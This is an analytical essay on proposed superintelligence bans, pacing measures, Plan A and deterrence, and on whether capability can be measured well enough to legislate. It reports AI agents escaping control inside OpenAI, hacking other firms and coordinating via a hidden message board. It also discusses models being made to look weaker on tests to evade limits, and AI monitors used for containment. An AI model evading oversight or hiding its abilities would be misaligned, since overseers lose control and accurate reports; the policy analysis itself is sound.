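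A separate clause may matter more than the pause. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this outlaws the models people already use. The sponsors' press release supports the point, because it says that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. If Schlangen is right, the pause would mean little for the leading companies, because their existing systems would be illegal from the start and would stay illegal after the department finished its rules. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. That is true of systems without the traits,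 but it doesn't answer Schlangen's objection.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two supporters of the bill from inside the industry: a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the problem seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that companies in other industries aren't allowed to set safety rules based on their own tolerance for risk.

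The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What the bills leave for later

Legislators often leave technical details to regulators. A law on aircraft safety doesn't specify the thickness of a wing, because engineers already know how to calculate it and the regulator can adopt their methods. The two AI bills also leave technical decisions to regulators, but several of those decisions have no established method to adopt.

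The British draft's rules on training are the clearest case of a plan that depends on unsolved research. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions that keep AI systems from getting materially better at four skills, including hacking and manipulating people. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding these skills, and manage other abilities that might transfer to them. This would be hard for hacking, because a model that gets better at finding bugs in its user's program will usually get better at finding them in someone else's, and nobody has a reliable way to teach one without the other. Unless researchers solve this problem, the regulations would in effect restrict training in programming.

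Before issuing these rules, the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament which threats they address, how each precaution reduces the risk, and why the whole set is adequate but not excessive. This is a good, demanding standard, but the draft accepts "evidence or reasoning", so a minister could fill gaps in the research with argument. Parliament's control would also be weak, because the regulations would follow the negative procedure, under which they stand unless either House votes against them.

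The timing could also leave a company exposed to prosecution for up to three months without a safe way to report a mistake. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the government would have six months to set up protected channels for reporting accidents. However, no resource, skill or research goal legally counts as a precursor until the Home Secretary specifies it in regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for those regulations. Until they are made, only the ban on superintelligence itself would have much effect.

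| Text | Decision left open | Who would make it | Research it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | When superintelligence would be safe | Nobody named | A science of controlling AI that is more capable than people |
| British draft | Which customers appear in providers' returns | Home Secretary | A common measure of capacity for different chips |
| British draft | How to keep dangerous skills from improving | Home Secretary | Training methods that separate an ability from closely related ones |
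| British draft | When a skill is close to a dangerous level | Home Secretary | Tests that give warning before the danger is real |
| Sanders and Casar bill | What a company must show to get approval | New department | Evidence strong enough to certify a general model |
| Sanders and Casar bill | What counts as greatly accelerating AI research | Department and courts | A measure of how much AI contributes to research |

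Developing the measure of chip capacity mostly requires agreeing on definitions, and officials could probably have a usable one within months. Certifying a general model is far harder, and even the AI Security Institute can't currently do it. A new American department would face the same difficulty with less experience. It could refuse every application, which would turn the temporary pause into a lasting one, or approve systems on evidence that its own scientists consider insufficient.

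### Blueprints or advocacy?

The sponsors of both bills had reasons to introduce them despite little hope of passing them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sobel wrote that his bill would force the government to reckon with the threat. Sanders introduced his six weeks before the midterms and told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". ControlAI also sees a bill as a way to give lawmakers something definite to support or reject, the second step of its Direct Institutional Plan.

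The bills have had some success as advocacy. More than 70 British politicians have signed a letter calling for a prohibition, and other members of Congress have begun to write their own versions. The bills are uneven as draft law. The British draft's provisions on inspections, notices and reporting are detailed enough that a government could adopt them with modest changes, even without the ban. Its rules for AI developers are closer to a list of research problems assigned to a minister. The American bill sets a definite compute threshold and a sequence of approvals, but its precursor clause might prohibit far more than its sponsors say they intend.

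The American proposals are already getting narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban only self-improving AI, and only until federal safeguards exist. In November, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was developing its models, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then proposed a "skinny bill" on this for the new Congress, and thought it might win Republican votes.

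This is close to the first condition of *A Narrow Path*, which a forum critic had thought too unpopular to pass in a strong form. Casar is now betting that it is the most popular part. The existing bill gives his colleagues little help with the wording, because, as Schlangen points out, it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would have to specify how much help from AI is too much in companies where AI already writes code and runs experiments. Regulators would then need access to those companies' internal records to check compliance, and METR got such access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

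## The case against a ban, and the rival proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares Casar's worry about AI that builds its own successors and wants a federal law to slow the process, but he opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

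### Benefits that would come late or never

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many people who are ill today would die before a twenty-year ban like ControlAI's ended. Aguirre accepts that loss, but would keep tools such as AlphaFold legal. The size of the loss depends on how much medical progress depends on general AI, which neither side has measured.

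Waiting has other dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), lists some that advanced AI might reduce, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The risk from AI falls as alignment research advances, but the longer the wait, the greater the chance that one of these other disasters happens first. Alexander thinks further delay would start to do more harm than good decades from now, which is compatible with ControlAI's twenty years but not with the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

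wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that any pause would become permanent. In this forum writer's view, only two forces drive AI forward: the steady improvement of chips and the rapid growth of investment. A pause would frighten investors away, and restarting would be hard. Never developing superintelligence, wolajacy writes, would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk".

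That account leaves out better algorithms, and some work on them would continue without a boom. The objection is therefore stronger against MIRI's draft, which also restricts research, than against Aguirre's plan.

It also depends on the numbers. Suppose that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe without a pause, *q* the risk after one, and *r* the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Pausing is then the better choice if

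(1 − r)(1 − q) > 1 − p

If a pause cut the risk from 10% to 1%, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent were below about 9%. *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, gives an example in which regulation cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. With those figures, a pause would be worthwhile even if it had a 58% chance of becoming permanent. People who disagree about a ban may therefore value the benefits equally and disagree only about the danger.

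### How much evidence is there of danger?

Nobody can show directly that a superintelligence would escape control, because none has been built. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

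Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is coming. Alexander wrote that if AI will bring only a few modest innovations, his argument for slowing it down doesn't matter much. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would still matter, because people would lose those innovations for no reason.

Supporters of a ban point to the events of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been using what amounted to a shared message board for months, and according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered it only after the attack. No one was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could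 take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

These incidents show that agents can pursue aims nobody gave them and that a leading developer can miss this for months. They don't show that superintelligence would cause extinction, but a sceptic now has to explain why more capable agents would be easier to supervise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where not knowing where the edge lies is a reason to stop the car. Someone who doubts that the danger exists won't accept the comparison, but to justify continuing AI development at full speed, they need to be fairly confident that it doesn't.

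### Who would control the computers?

A ban gives its enforcers power over computing, and critics expect that power to grow. Alexander points out that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, stopping progress could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". MIRI's authors share this concern.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project warns that a government could use case-by-case safety assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a limit on computation would apply to all frontier companies equally. By that standard, the compute caps proposed by Aguirre and MIRI are less open to abuse than the British draft, which would let the Home Secretary halt work at a company that has broken no rule.

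The advocates answer that somebody will hold this power anyway, and Scher and colleagues fear that the present course would give it to a handful of people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related problem with leaving the matter to industry. He notes that Amodei proposes to slow a race that his own company is winning, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed it. The worry about state power supports limits that apply to everyone and that courts can review more than it supports having no limits, because the companies' decisions already affect people who have no say in them.

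### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

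His September essay proposes three steps, which needn't happen in this order. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

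The November essay also outlines legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Under a speed limit, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

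This speed limit addresses the same danger as the first condition of *A Narrow Path*, the ban on AI improving AI, but would be easier to enforce because an inspector could count days instead of deciding how much GPT-4 had contributed to GPT-5. Someone would still have to judge which models are "significantly" better and which uses count as AI research. The AI Futures Project, which has proposed a nine-month version, thinks auditors could learn to distinguish those uses from others "with some iteration".

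### What Anthropic's delays buy

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model in research on future models. Anthropic had already made temporary changes to its pace by early September, when Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

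Several forecasters have estimated how much time such measures gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by the project's Larsen and Dean (2026), examines a stricter measure, a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

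| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research; 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research |
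| At most 15% of computing power for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress becomes explosive |

The pretraining delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods have a similar weakness, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude stand between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days if all research stopped during each one, but the model's figure is less than half of that.

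These estimates are rough, and the agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock isn't independent confirmation, because both used the same model. The model's developers have also changed their forecasts sharply. As late as August, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that AI would match the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. METR thought that speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Even so, the first delay in the table would have to be more than a hundred times longer to reach the year that Amodei hopes for.

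Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate of a 2 to 3 day delay, because Anthropic may give up a large part of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time, and better protection for the model's weights could be worth far more than the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

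### Stronger brakes

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The AI Futures Project responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with four options for American law:

- Pause improvements temporarily, for example by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
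- Reserve perhaps 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, and make companies publish that research. A company that did capabilities work under the safety label would then be sharing the results with its competitors.
- Let AI assist with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- Have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and set a maximum.

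The example for the last option allows about 1% a month. If each of three companies ran that risk independently, the total would reach 40% in 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The authors admit that this limit is far higher than the one in aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They suggest it because they doubt companies could get the risk much lower during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI extremely fast. The option also requires a science of risk assessment that barely exists. The nine-month rule needs much less new research, which may be why Amodei and his critics both like some version of it.

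Larsen and Dean expect that the year gained by their 15% cap would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, if China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause.

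### Plan A: a joint slowdown

The durable deal that the AI Futures Project has in mind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario, which its authors present as a recommendation and not a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the plan would work:

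1. The two governments order the few companies that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries check the factories.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that the search would find 98.5%.
3. All these chips go to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready.
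4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models at these sites, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. Other countries that follow the rules get access to the AI and a share of the wealth.
5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. Very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment.
6. Once researchers are very certain that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to make policy, and superintelligence comes later.

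Until step 6, safety doesn't depend on the AIs being trustworthy. Their data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries monitor everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that containing even weaker systems would be hard, though Plan A would at least remove the pressure to move fast.

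### Why not simply halt?

Plan A's first three steps resemble MIRI's draft agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S". After that, MIRI would hold AI roughly where it is, while Plan A lets it advance under supervision. Alexander gives the authors' reasons:

- Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume.
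- Some chips stay hidden. A government that secretly kept 1.5% of its computing power might need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, but it would get there eventually.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so the hardware that could break the deal becomes steadily easier to hide.

The unaccounted-for 1.5% of chips is a bigger problem for MIRI's proposed halt than for Plan A. It amounts to 15,000 of every million H100s, and by MIRI's estimates that many could reach its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 20 hours. Plan A's supervised projects would have nearly all the chips and could stay well ahead of a secret project, whereas a halt would stop legal AI development from advancing and give a secret project time to overtake it.

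Plan A takes the world much closer to superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. If the treaty collapsed in 2036, both countries would have far more powerful AI than they do now. The plan includes measures meant to make progress reversible, such as giving each country a switch to destroy the other's new chips if the deal ends.

In the discussion of Plan A's launch, one commenter argued that it doesn't do enough to stop researchers from sharing a discovery that would let modest hardware run a superintelligence. A co-author replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, but that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The co-author also called MIRI's Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The choice between the two plans depends on whether one expects a treaty to last until alignment research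 is finished, and there is little evidence about how long either will last.

Plan A also assumes unusually good government, since the United States makes only wise decisions in its scenario. It aims to portray China's behavior realistically, and argues that China would accept the plan because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a proposal that needs no treaty and resembles Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario. The three expect the sabotage to start with cyberattacks on training runs and to go as far as strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

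Deterrence through threatened sabotage relies on fear, which governments may find easier than trust. But rivals are becoming harder to watch, because an increasing share of progress happens inside companies, without a conspicuous new data centre. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, was unsure how fast the company was progressing. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a better estimate without permission, and a mistake could start a war. Sabotage also doesn't solve alignment, so the threat would have to last until someone did.

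### Where each position stands

| Position | How dangerous is superintelligence? | How long a stop? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause (wolajacy) | A moderate risk, preferable to never building it | None | Nobody needs to |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Serious, but very small with the right choices | No stop; an extra year or two | Companies with embedded evaluators; democratic governments; China as far as anyone can verify |
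| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Takeover is likely at full speed | About ten years' delay, with supervised progress | The United States and China, auditing each other |
| Sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | A threat to the security of every rival state | As long as the threats work | Rival states |
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | Could cause extinction | Twenty years | National regulators, then an international commission |
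| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | Could cause extinction | Until something like provable guarantees of safety exist | National regulators, then an international agency |
| Draft agreement (MIRI) | Extinction, whoever builds it | Possibly decades | The United States and China, by consensus |

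## Can superintelligence be defined and measured well enough to ban?

A ban on superintelligence is harder to check than a waiting period because it needs a definition that a court can apply to a particular model. The definitions published so far differ. Some depend on whether a system is smarter than people, and others on whether it could overpower them.

### One imagined model, several verdicts

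The introduction to the Statement on Superintelligence describes AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though the one-sentence statement itself doesn't define the word. Sanders and Casar set a lower bar with a ban on any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their ban also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

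The British draft by ControlAI covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with people. The kill-switch amendment that ControlAI helped to write uses a different definition, covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

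Suppose a company finishes a model in 2027 that does most office work about as well as a competent professional and breaks into protected networks better than any human team. It is worse than the best scientists at choosing what to study, and the company keeps it under constant supervision.

| Definition | Covers the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | The best scientists still outperform it |
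| Sanders and Casar, human cognition | Yes | It matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, disempowerment | Unclear | Hacking might undermine a government without overthrowing it |
| Sanders and Casar, precursor traits | Yes | It can hack into computers |
| British draft | Probably | It could disable police or military networks |
| Kill-switch amendment | Probably not | It would also have to escape oversight and upend international stability |
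| MIRI's draft agreement | Probably not | Nothing suggests that it could destroy humanity |

If the company removed the hacking skill, the model would probably no longer meet the British definition but would still be superintelligent under the American one. If the company instead improved the model's scientific judgement until nobody could beat it at anything, it would meet the statement's definition too, while its status under the British definition might not change. Two governments that had each banned "superintelligence" could therefore disagree about whether a company had built it, which would complicate the international agreements that both bills call for.

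The American definition is so broad mainly because of the word "match". Most researchers use "AGI" for a system that matches people across many tasks, so the permanent ban on superintelligence would start at AGI. The sponsors' summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert.

The British definition is broad in a different way, because it doesn't require a system to be generally intelligent or to act on its own. The draft also counts anything as AI if it adapts its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify. A narrow program that a hostile state could use to cripple police communications might therefore legally count as a superintelligence.

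### Precursors in the British draft

ControlAI's draft divides the precursors it restricts into resources, skills and research goals, which it calls "accelerants".

A precursor resource is a measurable input essential to developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list computing power as one and may add others. Chips count only if they are designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work, so an office laptop wouldn't count, but a warehouse of gaming cards set up for training probably would.

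A precursor skill is an ability whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four:

- Cybersecurity attack means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- Human manipulation means persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that go against public safety, public health or national security. Speech and opinions protected by human-rights law are exempt, so talking someone into an unpopular view doesn't count.
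- Financial resource acquisition means getting hold of enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, staff or services.
- High-risk technology development means designing, making or procuring technology that seriously endangers the public, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". It still counts as independent if a person merely provides access or carries out the system's instructions.

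An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. The government may prescribe tests and thresholds, but the results are not conclusive evidence. This definition matters because training that aims at a material improvement in a skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. If the improvement was accidental, the court presumes there was a substantial risk, and the remaining question is whether the developer took it seriously enough.

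The draft names one accelerant, automated AI research and development. It prohibits working towards AI that does AI research to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, training and testing systems, generating training data, designing rewards and running entire projects. It also includes designing AI chips, which Miotti had been willing to allow under *A Narrow Path*.

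An AI has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. For the four skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count, but the clause on research doesn't exclude it, so a company might stay within the law by having an engineer approve every stage without reviewing it.

### Have today's models crossed these lines?

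Hacking ability can be measured fairly clearly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. The conditions favoured the models because AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

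These results are enough to show the draft's cybersecurity skill. They don't show that either model is a superintelligence under the British definition, since an undefended company network is a much easier target than an intelligence service. Having the skill wouldn't be an offence in itself, but the draft tells developers to avoid material improvements, and few experts would deny that the step from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did, is one.

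Automated research is harder to judge. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The British offence depends on whether a person approved each stage beforehand, but the estimate measures who led the work. An inspector would therefore need the approval records as well, even though a quarter of a leading company's research sounds like "a substantial extent".

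Anthropic's experiments are consistent with its estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one in which AI agents using about $18,000 of computing closed 97% of a performance gap on a research task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. In another, Claude matched a researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

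Under the American bill, a system has a precursor trait if it can automate AI research or "greatly" accelerate it. In its August risk report, as summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. A speed-up of 3 times is great by any normal standard, but 1.3 arguably isn't, so even an evaluator with unusual access couldn't have told a court whether AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research.

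Schlangen objected in Reason that this precursor clause outlaws today's models. The main definition might do so too. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like settings. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. A prosecutor could rely on the higher score because the bill covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach human level. The prosecutor could also cite the models' record in programming and hacking, and would then have a respectable case that today's models already match people across "a broad range".

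METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses in judgement are good evidence that nobody has built what the statement describes, because a system doesn't meet that description if people are still better at even one important task.

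### Does the score reflect the ability that matters?

A court can rely on a measure of superintelligence only if the score reflects the ability the law covers and a second examiner would get much the same result. Developers must not be able to lower the score without making the model weaker. The measure also has to give warning before a system can defeat the police, because prosecution would be of little use after that.

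The most discussed candidate in late 2026 is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure for AI companies. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.90 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens (e^0.90 ≈ 2.5). Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a level they won't cross until they have reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

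In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw problems with using it as a limit. His examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
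| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A legal limit on loss, set at 0.89, would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, and loss doesn't reflect that gain.

A capability index avoids this problem because it uses the finished model's results on many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a set of online notes, explains that the method comes from *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*'s statistical basis, item response theory, which exam boards also use. In its usual form, a model with capability C is expected to score

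1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Analysts fit all the C and D values together, so they can compare models that never took the same test. But the index can only reflect what its benchmarks contain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up since 2024, and warned that this might not hold for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

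METR's time horizon is easier to explain to a jury. It is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law that treated every tenfold increase as equally dangerous would misjudge at least one of them.

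Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts capability scores into task lengths. Even so, a gap this large could affect whether a system counts as matching a human professional.

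*A Narrow Path* proposes comparing AI directly with remote workers, which is more likely to be a valid test than any of these measures. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a similar benchmark in October 2025 from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. The best agent at the time could fully automate 2.5% of them, even though such agents already scored highly on narrower tests. That figure is far out of date, but the benchmark shows that the comparison is practical for work that clients can describe and judge.

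### Would a second examiner agree?

The same model scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100% with another, so a score can depend heavily on how the examiner runs the test. A statute could name one official setup, but the test would then fail to measure what the model can do with a better one.

Capability indices also come in different versions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o3 a score of 146.8, with a confidence interval from 143.9 to 148.9, while Anthropic's version gives it 149. According to notes on *Epoch AI*, the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic added many private benchmarks. If a law banned everything above 148 without naming the version, whether o3 was legal would depend on which index was used.

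The uncertainty is much greater for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks of that length, and often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. A measurement with a twelvefold range would be unlikely to support a criminal conviction.

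Loss is more precise, but only within one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900:

900 ÷ 1,000 tokens = 0.90

900 ÷ 1,300 tokens ≈ 0.69

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would seem to have reached a critical level only because its developer cuts words into smaller pieces. Dividing by the number of characters instead would easily fix this. The companies would also have to test on the same text, but OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own private code.

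### A limit rewards looking weak

AI companies normally want high scores, but under a ban they would want low ones, at least on whatever test the law uses. Most existing benchmarks were designed to catch inflated scores rather than deliberately low ones.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because −ln(0) is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might miss an unusual training objective or a dataset that makes a model predict text worse without making it less useful, and it might be unclear whether either counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities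 the company may have hidden.

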